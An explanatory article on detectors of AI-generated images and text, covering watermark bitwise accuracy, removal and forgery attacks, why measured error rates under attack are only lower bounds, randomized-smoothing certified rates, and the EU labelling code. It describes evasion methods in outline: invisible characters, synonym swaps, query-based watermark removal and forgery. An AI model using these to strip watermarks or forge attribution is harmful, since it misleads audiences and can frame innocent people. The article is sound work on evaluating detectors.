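# Certified false negative and false positive rates for detectors of AI-generated content

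## Detectors of generated content and their two error rates

A detector of AI-generated content is a program that judges whether an AI system made an image, text or other item. It can miss generated items (false negatives) or flag items that people made (false positives). Developers can measure both error rates on a test set, but the results cover only the alterations to the items that they tried, and an adversary may find a worse one. A certified error rate is a proven upper bound on the share of mistakes, valid for every alteration up to a stated size. The term comes from work on images with hidden watermarks.

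### Watermarks and traces

A watermark detector checks for a signal that someone, usually the company that runs the generator, deliberately put into the item. Google, for example, embeds a watermark called SynthID in content that its models produce. A trace detector looks for statistical marks that generation leaves unintentionally, such as unusual frequencies in an image or, in text, a long run of words that a language model rates as highly probable. Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023), in *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*, call the two approaches proactive and passive detection.

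*If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) describes trace detection and watermark detection as the same statistical test. The test starts by assuming that the item comes from the distribution of natural content, and rejects that assumption if there is enough evidence against it. The evidence available to a trace detector shrinks as generators improve, because their output drifts toward natural content and nothing prevents it from coming arbitrarily close. A watermark deliberately shifts the output in a direction that depends on a secret key, and the shift remains when the generator improves. However, a watermark detector is useless against output from a generator that embeds no watermark, and anyone can run an openly available generator of this kind.

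*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty trace detectors on images from ten generators released between December 2022 and May 2026. The best accuracy fell from 99.5% on the 2022 generators to 76% on the 2026 ones; guessing would score 50%. *SoK*, a survey by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), reports that the error rates of trace detectors come from tests on limited datasets and are typically above 1 in 1,000.

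### A score and a threshold

Both kinds of detector compute a score for the item and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. For example, *RAW* (Xian, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2024) adds a learned pattern to each image and trains a classifier that outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the image is to contain the pattern.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, use a common method of choosing thresholds for text detectors. They scored a set of human-written documents with each of nine trace detectors and set each detector's threshold at the score that 99% of those documents stayed below. On new human-written documents, the detectors then flagged about 1%, as intended. The share of machine-written documents they flagged varied widely. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, flagged 74%, while an older method that uses only the average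 probability of the words flagged 21%.

Lowering the threshold would reduce false negatives by flagging more of the machine-written documents, but it would also increase false positives by flagging more human-written ones. Reducing both error rates requires a score that better separates the two kinds of document.

### The two rates, and what "positive" means

The false negative rate is the share of generated items that the detector fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it flags. For a watermark detector, the false negative rate is the share of watermarked items it fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked items it flags. An image from another company's generator without a watermark therefore counts as unwatermarked, so the detector is correct not to flag it.

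The false negative rate is the share of machine-written items that a detector misses, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written items that it flags. Neither is the chance that a flagged item is human-written. If a school receives 10,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 26% flags 74 of the machine-written essays and 99 of the others, so more than half of the flagged essays are human-written.

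Measuring either rate also requires knowing where the items came from, which is often harder for one rate than for the other. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports false positive rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays that predate ChatGPT. The rates were very low when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. Counting the label "mixed" as well raised Pangram's rate a lot but GPTZero's only slightly. When the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold. They could not measure the false negative rate because nobody knew which of the later applicants had used AI.

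Throughout, "positive" means "flagged as generated", which is the usual convention. For example, in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026), the false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked images that score above the threshold. Under this convention, a false positive is a Type I error and a false negative is a Type II error.

Some papers reverse the convention, which makes their guarantees easy to misread. Xian and colleagues start by assuming that the image is watermarked, so their "false positive" is a watermarked image that the detector misses. Their provable guarantee on the false positive rate is therefore a guarantee on the false negative rate in the usual terms. Hashmi and colleagues propose a detector that certifies images as authentic, so their false positive is a generated image certified as authentic, which is also a false negative in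 the usual terms. They use "certify" to mean issuing that label, with a threshold tuned on sample images, rather than proving a result that covers every alteration.

### Bitstring watermarks and bitwise accuracy

The watermark in most of the certified work on images is a string of bits. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, the paper that introduced certified false negative and false positive rates, describe such a scheme in terms of three components:

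- the true watermark, a fixed string of *m* bits that the provider of the generator chooses
- the encoder, which takes an image and the true watermark and produces a watermarked image that looks almost the same
- the decoder, which takes an image and outputs *m* bits

HiDDeN, the watermarking method they build on, uses neural networks for its encoder and decoder. Developers train the two together so that the watermarked image stays close to the original and the decoder recovers the embedded bits.

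The decoder outputs *m* bits for any image at all, including a holiday photograph that never went near the encoder. Getting bits out therefore proves nothing. What counts is how well they agree with the true watermark, and the measure of agreement is bitwise accuracy:

$$\text{bitwise accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of decoded bits that match the true watermark}}{m}$$

If the true watermark is 10110 and the decoder outputs 10010, four of the five bits match and the bitwise accuracy is 0.8. Watermarked images should score close to 1 and unwatermarked ones around 0.5. The provider sets a detection threshold τ between these two values, and the detector flags an image when its bitwise accuracy is at least τ.

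### The false positive rate for 30 bits

Jiang and colleagues use 30 bits and τ = 0.83. Since 0.83 × 30 is 24.9, the detector flags an image when 25 or more bits match.

How often would that happen to an image with no watermark? Suppose that each decoded bit matches the true watermark with probability one half, independently of the others, like the toss of a fair coin. Then all 2^30 patterns of matches and mismatches are equally likely, and the false positive rate is the share of patterns with at least 25 matches. There are 142,506 ways to get exactly 25 matches, 27,405 ways to get 26, then 4,060, 435, 30 and finally a single way to get all 30. So

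$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{174{,}437}{2^{30}} \approx 0.00016,$$

or about 1.6 in 10,000. The paper gives the rate for this threshold as below 1 in 10,000, which is slightly too low. It would be right for a detector that required 26 matches, where the rate drops to about 0.3 in 10,000. Longer watermarks allow a more lenient threshold: with 256 bits, 159 matches (62%) are enough to keep the rate under 1 in 10,000.

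The coin-flip assumption is justified by the provider's choice of watermark. Jiang and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper that the provider should pick the true watermark uniformly at random. The decoder turns any given photograph into a particular string, and a randomly drawn watermark matches each bit of that string with probability exactly one half. The figure of 1.6 in 10,000 is therefore correct for every photograph, but only before the watermark is drawn.

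But the provider draws the watermark once and then uses it on millions of images. The false positive rate for that watermark depends on how the decoder's output varies from one photograph to the next, which the draw does not affect. Suppose a bad decoder returns the same 30 bits for every unwatermarked photograph. The detector flags all of these photographs if the watermark matches at least 25 of those bits, which has probability 1.6 in 10,000, and flags none of them otherwise. The formula correctly predicts the average false positive rate over draws, but with this decoder the rate for any one watermark is either 0 or 1.

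Real decoders are nowhere near that bad, but their bits may not behave like fair coin flips. A neural decoder responds to image content, and photographs have a lot of content in common, so some bits may be biased toward 0 or 1 and some may be correlated. Xian and colleagues warn that the formula could be wrong for this reason. *Watermark-Based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls a watermarking method γ-random if the decoded bits of non-AI content are independent and each is 1 with a probability between 0.5 − γ and 0.5 + γ. A fair coin has γ = 0. In the paper's experiments some bits were biased, although the detector still flagged almost no real images. Bias can raise the false positive rate when it happens to favor the true watermark. If every one of the 30 bits matched with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, the false positive rate would be about 11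 in 10,000, nearly seven times the rate for fair coin flips. γ measures only bias, and a method with correlated bits isn't γ-random for any γ because the definition requires independence.

Measuring a false positive rate this small by running the detector on real photographs requires a large sample. The certification experiments used 1,000 non-AI images per dataset. If the true rate is 1.6 in 10,000, a sample of that size has an 85% chance of containing no false positives.

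### Removal and forgery

The discussion so far assumes that nobody has tampered with the images. A removal attack changes a watermarked image to push its bitwise accuracy below τ, which produces a false negative if it succeeds. A forgery attack changes an unwatermarked image to raise its bitwise accuracy to τ or above, which produces a false positive if it succeeds. In the 30-bit example, a watermarked image whose bits all match escapes detection once six of them flip, and an unwatermarked photograph that starts with 15 matches needs ten more to be flagged. Attackers can use ordinary editing, such as JPEG compression or added noise, or search for a change tailored to the decoder.

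The two errors harm different people. False negatives harm people who mistake generated content for authentic content, such as the audience of a disinformation campaign, the target of a tailored scam, or a teacher grading work that the student didn't write. Zhao and colleagues also include the developers of later models, who end up with generated material in their training data that they would rather have filtered out.

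False positives hurt people who did nothing wrong. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts a test by Weixin Liang and colleagues of seven text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The low rates on admissions essays suggest that some current detectors do far better than those early tools on unaltered text. Shill and Nandi tested altered text by inserting zero-width characters, which a reader cannot see, into human-written documents. One older detector, with its threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human text, flagged 98% of the altered documents. Removing the characters reversed the effect, but a writer first has to know that they are there.

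Forging a watermark can also harm the supposed source of the content. Someone who can plant a company's watermark in a real or doctored photograph can make it look like the output of that company's model. If the provider gives each user a separate watermark, as in the attribution scheme of Jiang and colleagues, a forger could in principle frame a particular user, although that is hard without inside knowledge. For text, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) judge in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* that existing schemes offer limited protection against false attribution.

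### The size of a change

An attacker who can change an image without limit can always defeat the detector, for example by painting the image black. Any guarantee must therefore cover only changes up to a certain size, which requires a way to measure that size.

A perturbation, written δ, is the altered image minus the original, pixel by pixel. Take a grey image of three pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

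| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Altered | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Perturbation δ | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0 |

The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here that is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, ignoring sign, which here is 0.04. If the attacker also changes the third pixel by 0.04, the ℓ∞ norm stays at 0.04 while the ℓ2 norm rises to about 0.064. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel separately, while an ℓ2 limit caps the combined change, which the attacker can concentrate on a few pixels or spread across all of them.

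Jiang and colleagues state their certified rates for an ℓ2 limit, written R, while Hashmi and colleagues test attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. These limits are not directly comparable. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 brightness values, three per pixel. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 7, while an ℓ2 norm of 1, spread evenly, changes each value by little more than one step.

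## Why error rates cannot be measured against an unknown attacker

Suppose a developer has set a perturbation limit for an image watermark and wants to know the worst-case error rate, which is the rate if every image received the most damaging perturbation within the limit. They could attack 1,000 watermarked images without exceeding the limit and count how many escape detection, but the result would hold only for the attacks they ran. Nobody knows the worst attacks, so Jiang and colleagues saw no way to measure the worst-case rate and proposed certified rates instead.

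### An error rate is an average over given items

Testing measures a detector's error rates well when there is no attacker. If a detector misses 10 of 1,000 unaltered watermarked images, the estimated false negative rate is 1%, and the true rate probably lies between 0.5% and 1.8%. A larger test narrows that range. This works because the test images come from the same source as the images the detector will process later, and nobody picked either set with the detector in mind. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) that the average error on such a test set is an unbiased estimate, neither too high nor too low on average.

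An error rate averaged over random perturbations can hide rare failures. If one perturbation in a billion defeats the detector, a test with a million random perturbations will almost certainly miss it. The measured rate will still be an accurate estimate of how often random perturbations defeat the detector.

### An attacker chooses the items

An attacker needs only one perturbation that works, so a detector failure that is extremely rare among random perturbations can happen in every attack. If each of the 1,000 test images has a few perturbations within the limit that remove the watermark, the same detector has a false negative rate close to 0% for random perturbations and 100% for an attacker who can find those few.

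The attacker can also study the detector for as long as they like after the developer has finalized and released it. The attacker's altered images will depend on the detector's weaknesses, so no test set collected before release can represent them.

Uesato and colleagues define "adversarial risk" as the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause for each item, averaged over all items. The average is easy to estimate from a sample, but the maximum is hard to find even for a single image.

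### Searching 49,152 dimensions

The images in Jiang and colleagues' experiments measure 128 by 128 pixels, so a perturbation consists of 49,152 numbers. Trying every combination is infeasible, because even if each value could only go one step up or down, the number of combinations would have nearly 15,000 digits.

Random sampling doesn't help much either. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer with the smallest one that does so in a random direction. For an image with *d* brightness values, the random one has to be about √*d* times as large, or about 222 times for the 49,152 values here. If the smallest perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 1, or about one brightness step per value, a random one would need a norm of about 222. That would change the typical value by the full range from black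 to white, destroying the image.

Random tests can miss a small perturbation that defeats the detector because, in a space with 49,152 dimensions, nearly every random direction runs almost parallel to the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat near the image, and a perturbation of norm 0.5 aimed straight at it would defeat the detector. Each random perturbation of norm 1 would then have less than a 1 in 10^3000 chance of defeating it.

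Real boundaries are curved. Fawzi and colleagues proved their result for boundaries that curve only slightly, and found that it accurately predicted how several image classifiers behaved. Random sampling could be more informative if the boundary were strongly curved, but a tester would have to know the curvature first.

Attackers use the detector's responses, rather than random sampling, to work out which changes bring the image closer to the boundary, and this often finds a damaging perturbation quickly. But the search stops when small adjustments no longer help, and a worse perturbation may exist elsewhere. If the search finds no perturbation that makes the detector fail on an image, that doesn't prove that none exists.

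### A measured rate can only be too low

The share of images in a test set on which an attack succeeds is a lower bound on the worst-case error rate for the whole set. Each success is a worst-case error, but another attack might also succeed on images where this one failed. Uesato and colleagues make the same point in statistical terms, describing the risk measured under any particular attack as biased downwards.

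Attacks can therefore provide good evidence against a detector but only weak evidence for one. A measured false negative rate of 90% shows that the watermark is easy to remove, but if the measured rate is 2%, the worst-case rate could still be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

### Where the worst case can be computed

A developer can measure the exact worst-case error rate if the attacker can only choose from a finite list of edits, because the developer can try them all. For example, JPEG compression has about 100 quality settings. A developer could apply every setting to every test image and record whether any of them causes an error. This would give the exact worst-case rate for single JPEG compressions of those images. But the list grows quickly when edits can be applied in sequence. Twenty-four edits make 13,824 sequences of three, even if each edit has only one strength.

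Researchers can also compute the exact worst case for some neural networks, even though the number of possible perturbations is infinite. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) does this for networks whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once we know which units pass their numbers on and which output zero, the network reduces to a linear function, whose worst input is easy to find. The program first identifies the units that no allowed perturbation can switch from one behaviour to the other, so it has to consider both possibilities only for the rest. In one network that recognizes handwritten digits, an average of 121 out of 4,804 units per image remained undecided.

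For that network, with each pixel allowed to change by up to a tenth of the brightness range, the exact worst-case error rate was 4.38%, and a standard strong attack found errors on 4.11% of the images. The gap was much wider for a version of the network trained and tested with perturbations four times as large. The exact rate was 48.98%, but the attack found errors on only 39.22% of the images, missing a fifth of the vulnerable ones.

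The computation time depends on how the network was trained as well as on its size. A second network with the same architecture but different training took 39 times as long per image. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, Tjeng and colleagues could only establish that its worst-case error rate was between 4.21% and 7.21%.

Verification programs have improved since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call the verification of neural networks an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on an annual contest for such programs. One of the contest's image classifiers has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, so a watermark decoder with 49,152 inputs would not be too large to enter. But a program can run out of time without reaching an answer, and some researchers who proposed tasks simplified their networks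 to make them manageable. The contest's vision transformers, a type of image network, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The perturbation limit for them is a single brightness step.

### Running the strongest known attack

The error in an attack's result is unknown unless someone has computed the exact answer, and then the attack is no longer needed. A developer who runs the strongest available attack therefore cannot know whether the error is small enough to accept, even if a strong attack can come within 0.3 percentage points of the exact answer.

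The error in these measurements has sometimes been very large. Uesato and colleagues attacked five published defences for image classifiers with a stronger method than the original evaluations had used, under the same perturbation limits. The same reasoning applies to detectors, which are classifiers with two possible outputs.

| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
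|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 75% | below 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | 75% | 0% |
| Random changes to the input | 36% | below 1% |
| Non-differentiable changes to the input | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | below 47% |

Four of the defences lost nearly all their measured accuracy under the stronger attack. The damaging perturbations already existed, and the defences had only made them hard for the usual attacks to find. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, was the only defence without a large reported drop. The accuracies measured before the stronger attack did not distinguish it, because two of the defences that failed had scored higher.

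### Letting the attacker adapt

A weak attack is an unfair test, so perhaps the tester should design an attack for the particular detector, with full knowledge of how it works. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. It raises the lower bound on the detector's worst-case error rate, often well above what a standard attack would show.

The history of adaptive attacks is also the best reason to distrust a low measured error rate. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe that few of the many defences designed to withstand adaptive attacks had succeeded, and that other researchers quickly showed most proposals to be wrong. They say this is largely because security is hard to evaluate. An adaptive attack is only as good as its designer, who may also have invented the defence and may have little reason to keep looking after the first few ideas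 fail.

Developers can also include the attacks when they train a watermark. Jiang and colleagues note that this protects the watermark against those attacks but not necessarily against others. In their earlier work, a strong removal attack still defeated a watermark trained this way, without visibly damaging the images.

A developer can test a detector only against attacks that exist today, but the watermarked images will stay in circulation for years. An attacker can later attack them with methods developed after the test.

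### Assuming that the attacker knows little

The attacks above often rely on full knowledge of the detector. A developer could keep the decoder secret and measure the error rate against an attacker who doesn't have it. Secrecy makes attacks harder, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge progress in defending against attackers who lack access to the model.

A detector has to return results to be useful, and attackers can learn from those results. Jiang and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker learns only whether the detector flags an image. It always succeeds at both removing and forging watermarks, and the number of queries affects only how small the perturbation can be.

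The geometry also helps attackers with partial knowledge. Fawzi and colleagues considered an attacker who can search only a random subset of directions. Searching 1% of the dimensions is enough to find a perturbation about 10 times as large as the smallest one that works. With a single random direction, the perturbation has to be 222 times as large as the smallest one. This again assumes a nearly flat boundary.

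Limiting the attacker's knowledge also doesn't solve the measurement problem. Nobody knows the best strategy for an attacker who can only submit images and read the detector's answers, so the measured rate is still only a lower bound, now for a weaker class of attackers. It also stops applying if the decoder leaks. This is why Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the watermark, including the true bits and the decoder's parameters. Hashmi and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows their detection method and thresholds.

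### Calibrating the threshold on attacked images

A developer can move the threshold to compensate for an attack instead of measuring the damage it does. Hashmi and colleagues took this approach after attacking twenty existing trace detectors. They used 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images and changed each brightness value by at most 8/255. All twenty detectors fell below 2% accuracy, and twelve fell to 0%, because the attack reversed nearly all the correct verdicts on both real and generated images. OmniAID, the most accurate detector before the attack, went from 93.25% to 0%. D3, the most accurate after it, went from 83.9% to 1.75%.

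Their own detector looks for an input that would make a known generator reproduce the image, then compares the reproduction with the original. A close match means the generator could have made the image. A poor match gives a high authenticity score. The detector certifies the image as authentic if the score reaches the threshold for every generator it tries, and otherwise gives no verdict.

To set a generator's threshold, Hashmi and colleagues score a sample of its images and choose the value that only 1% of them reach. For SD3 Medium, an image generator from 2024, this was 0.0365. They then attacked the same images with perturbations of up to 8/255 to raise their scores, and choosing a threshold in the same way gave 0.038. With this stricter threshold, at most 1% of generated images are wrongly certified under that attack, which is usually called a false negative rate of 1%.

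They also tested whether 24 common edits, such as cropping, compression and text overlays, would raise the score. Only heavy random noise pushed generated images past the original threshold, with a score of 0.0366, which was still below the stricter threshold. A simulated attacker who generated 100 images from one prompt and then perturbed the highest-scoring one reached only 0.0154.

These results are encouraging, but they are measurements under particular attacks. Hashmi and colleagues state that their bound holds within the perturbations they evaluated and "does not cover arbitrary adversarial transformations". A stronger search or a different kind of edit could exceed the threshold. Some edits, such as splicing two images together, are too open-ended to list and calibrate against.

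The attack also may not have been close to the worst possible one. The authenticity score comes from a long calculation, and the attack used an approximation of it, so it could have missed damaging perturbations. The small shift in the threshold could mean that the detector is hard to fool or that the attack was weak, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Even without an attacker, a threshold high enough to exclude generated images also excludes many real ones. When Hashmi and colleagues scored 3,000 images from Reddit, 37.2% reached the threshold calibrated for a 2022 generator, and between 1.8% and 2.6% reached the thresholds for newer generators. Most of the twenty existing detectors would do worse, certifying almost no real images if their thresholds were set to let through only 1% of generated ones.

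### Altering only the machine-written text

Hashmi and colleagues attacked both real and generated images. Tests of text detectors often alter only the machine-written documents and compare them with unaltered human writing. Shill and Nandi altered both human and machine-written documents when they tested nine detectors on two document collections, RAID and DetectRL. They left the thresholds unchanged.

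The difference shows up in a common measure called AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written document a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The older detector that uses only average word probability had an AUROC of 0.752 on unaltered RAID documents. When Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into only the machine-written documents, the AUROC rose to 0.996, which made the detector look almost perfect. When they inserted the characters into the human-written documents as well, it was 0.576, only a little better than guessing.

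This happens because the invisible characters raise the scores of both human and machine documents. On a scale where the average human document scored 0 and the average machine document scored 1 before the attack, Shill and Nandi found that the attack raised human documents by 2.3 and machine documents by 1.4. The altered machine documents therefore averaged 2.4, far above the unaltered human average of 0 but barely above the altered human average of 2.3.

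The false positive rates were correspondingly high. On DetectRL, two of the detectors flagged all 1,440 altered human documents. Across both collections, the AUROC appeared to improve in 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and attack when the attack altered only machine text, but none showed a significant improvement when the attack altered human text as well.

Good performance on unaltered text did not protect detectors against altered text. Fast-DetectGPT, another of the nine, can run on different language models. Switching to a larger pair of models raised its AUROC on unaltered RAID documents from 0.828 to 0.854, but also raised the share of altered human documents it flagged from 2% to 99.9%.

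Some alterations, unlike invisible characters, cannot be stripped from the text. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the share of machine-written documents that Binoculars flagged from 74% to 30%. The substitutions caused hardly any false positives, so testing only on human text would not have revealed this weakness.

### What the EU code asks developers to measure

From 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to mark generated content in a way that software can detect. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

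Companies that sign the code agree to measure their detectors' accuracy on unaltered content. The test has to include content from their own systems and from elsewhere, so that it measures both false negatives and false positives. They also check how accuracy varies with length, size and subject.

Companies then repeat the measurements on altered content. Some alterations are ordinary processing, including compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning, and the rest are deliberate attacks that copy, remove or tamper with the marks. Companies decide which attacks to include based on which threats they consider plausible, and the code encourages them to update that assessment often. They can choose to have outside experts help look for weaknesses. Until recognized benchmarks exist, companies can use their own.

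The requirements on accuracy and robustness are that a company measure both. They don't include a maximum error rate or a proven bound on errors under attacks the company hasn't tried. An unknown attacker may use one of those attacks, so the measurements can't establish the error rate against that attacker.

The code also makes the attacker's work easier by requiring signatories to offer a detector to people who may come across their content, usually for free, although they may restrict access for text watermarks. An open detector lets journalists check a suspicious image, but it also gives attackers the yes-or-no answers they need for the query attack. The code recommends limiting the number of queries, which slows the attack.

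Each company picks its own attacks, so two companies can report the same false negative rate after tests of very different difficulty. If two companies have equally good watermarks, the one that searches harder for damaging attacks will tend to report a higher rate.

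## Worst-case and certified error rates: definitions and how to read them

Developers usually can't compute a detector's worst-case error rate. Attacks give a lower bound on it, and a certified error rate is an upper bound.

### Worst-case rates

Write BA(x) for the bitwise accuracy of the watermark that the decoder reads from image x. The detector misses a watermarked image with perturbation δ if BA(x + δ) is below the threshold τ. For a test set X_w of watermarked images,

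$$\text{worst-case false negative rate} = \frac{1}{|X_w|}\sum_{x \in X_w}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 < R}\ \mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{BA}(x+\delta) < \tau\right]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The maximum is therefore 1 if some perturbation smaller than R makes the detector miss the image, and the formula gives the share of images for which such a perturbation exists. The worst-case false positive rate has the same form, with a set X_n of unwatermarked images and the condition BA(x + δ) ≥ τ.

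The formula takes the maximum separately for each image because an attacker can look at an image before deciding how to alter it. Suppose a test set has two images, A and B, and one perturbation removes the watermark only from A while another removes it only from B. The worst-case rate is 100%, but it would be 50% if the attacker had to add the same perturbation to both images.

A stricter definition could judge the detector by its worst image. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, considered this for a related measure and rejected it as uninteresting because one bad image would ruin the result. A detector that failed on one image in 1,000 would look as bad as one that failed on all of them.

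### Certified rates

Jiang and colleagues compute two numbers for each image, a lower and an upper bound on its bitwise accuracy after any perturbation smaller than R:

$$\underline{\mathrm{BA}}(x) \le \mathrm{BA}(x+\delta) \le \overline{\mathrm{BA}}(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_2 < R$$

They get these bounds by decoding many noisy copies of the image, as the next section explains. If the lower bound for a watermarked image is at least τ, no perturbation smaller than R can make the detector miss it. If the upper bound for an unwatermarked image is below τ, no such perturbation can make the detector flag it. In both cases the image counts as certified. The certified false negative rate (CFNR) and certified false positive rate (CFPR) are the shares of images that don't:

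$$\text{CFNR} = \frac{1}{|X_w|}\sum_{x \in X_w}\mathbb{1}\left[\underline{\mathrm{BA}}(x) < \tau\right], \qquad \text{CFPR} = \frac{1}{|X_n|}\sum_{x \in X_n}\mathbb{1}\left[\overline{\mathrm{BA}}(x) \ge \tau\right]$$

For example, if an unwatermarked photograph has a bitwise accuracy of 0.53 and an upper bound of 0.70, an attacker within the perturbation limit can't raise its accuracy to the detection threshold of 0.83. The photograph is therefore certified and doesn't add to the CFPR.

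The bounds hold only for the smoothed detector, which bases its decision on the noisy copies. For an ordinary decoder with no such analysis, the only safe bounds are 0 and 1, which make both certified rates 100%.

### The order of the three rates

Take one watermarked image. If an attack within the limit makes the detector miss it, then a damaging perturbation exists, so the image also counts toward the worst-case rate. If a damaging perturbation exists, it brings the bitwise accuracy below τ. The lower bound can't be higher than this accuracy, so it is also below τ and the image counts toward the CFNR. Adding up over all the images gives

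$$\text{empirical rate} \le \text{worst-case rate} \le \text{certified rate}$$

The same argument works for false positives, using the upper bound.

The argument compares the three rates image by image, so they must all refer to the same detector, images and limit R in the same norm. Published comparisons don't always meet these conditions. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which certifies a detector of malicious network traffic, concludes that its certification is conservative because accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. But the attacks had an ℓ∞ limit, while the certificates had an ℓ2 limit. The denominators also differed, as the paper acknowledges. Accuracy under attack was measured only on items that the detector had classified correctly before the attack, while certified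 accuracy was measured on all items.

Using different denominators can produce a large gap between rates computed from the same results. Suppose a detector classifies 80 of 100 items correctly, and an attack then fools it on eight of those 80. It still classifies 72 correctly, which is 90% of the 80 items but 72% of all 100.

Even Jiang and colleagues didn't use exactly the same detector for certification and attack. They computed the certified rates with 10,000 noisy copies per image, but to save computing time, they attacked a detector that used only 100. With fewer copies, the result depends more on chance, so an image close to the threshold could in principle be certified and still fail under an attack.

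*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) warns that people may mistake certificates for complete safety guarantees. Its certificates hold only for the stated perturbation limits, noise type, classifier and confidence level. A CFNR is therefore meaningless without its R and can't be transferred from one detector to another.

### An example with ten images

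Suppose a provider tests ten watermarked images with τ = 0.83. It computes the lower bound for each image at some limit R, then attacks each image without exceeding R:

| Image | Lower bound on bitwise accuracy | Bitwise accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.87 or higher | 0.90 or higher |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The attack gets image 10 past the detector, so the empirical false negative rate is 0.1. Seven images are certified and three are not, so the CFNR is 0.3.

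The worst-case rate is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Image 10 counts towards it and images 1 to 7 don't, but we don't know whether images 8 and 9 do, because both the attack and the certification failed on them. A stronger attack might succeed on image 8, which would raise the empirical rate to 0.2. A better proof might show that image 9 is safe, which would lower the CFNR to 0.2. If both happened, the worst-case rate would be exactly 0.2.

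### How the rates change with R

At R = 0 the attacker can't change anything, so the worst-case rate is the ordinary error rate on unaltered images. The certified rate is about the same, or slightly higher because the bounds include a margin for estimation error. A CFNR of 5% at some small R may therefore come mostly from images the detector misses even without an attack. Comparing it with the CFNR at R = 0 shows how much of it is due to the possibility of an attack.

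The worst-case rates never fall as R grows, because every perturbation allowed at a smaller R is still allowed at a larger one, and they eventually reach 100%. Two images of 128 by 128 pixels can't be further apart than √49,152, or about 222, so an attacker with R = 222 can turn any image into any other. The worst-case false negative rate is then 100% if there is any image the detector doesn't flag, and the worst-case false positive rate is 100% if there is any image it flags.

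The certified rates reach 100% much sooner. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, show that a finite number of noisy copies can only certify perturbations up to a certain size, even if the base detector gives the same answer on every copy. With *n* copies, noise with standard deviation σ and a probability α of a wrong certificate, this size is

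$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Jiang and colleagues use σ = 0.1, 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, which gives about 0.32. At any larger R, the certified rates are 100% no matter how robust the detector is. In a graph of certified accuracy against perturbation size, the curve falls gradually and then suddenly drops to zero at this point.

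### How the rates change with the threshold

Lowering τ makes it easier to certify watermarked images and harder to certify unwatermarked ones. In the example, lowering τ from 0.83 to 0.78 certifies image 8, whose lower bound is 0.80, and reduces the CFNR from 0.3 to 0.2. But the detector now flags images with at least 24 of 30 matching bits, instead of at least 25. If bits match like fair coin flips, the false positive rate without an attack rises from 1.6 to 7 in 10,000. The CFPR can also rise, since certifying an unwatermarked image now requires a lower upper bound. Jiang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied τ in steps of 0.05.

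The bounds for each image don't depend on the threshold τ, so a provider can compute them once and then work out both certified rates for every threshold without decoding more noisy copies.

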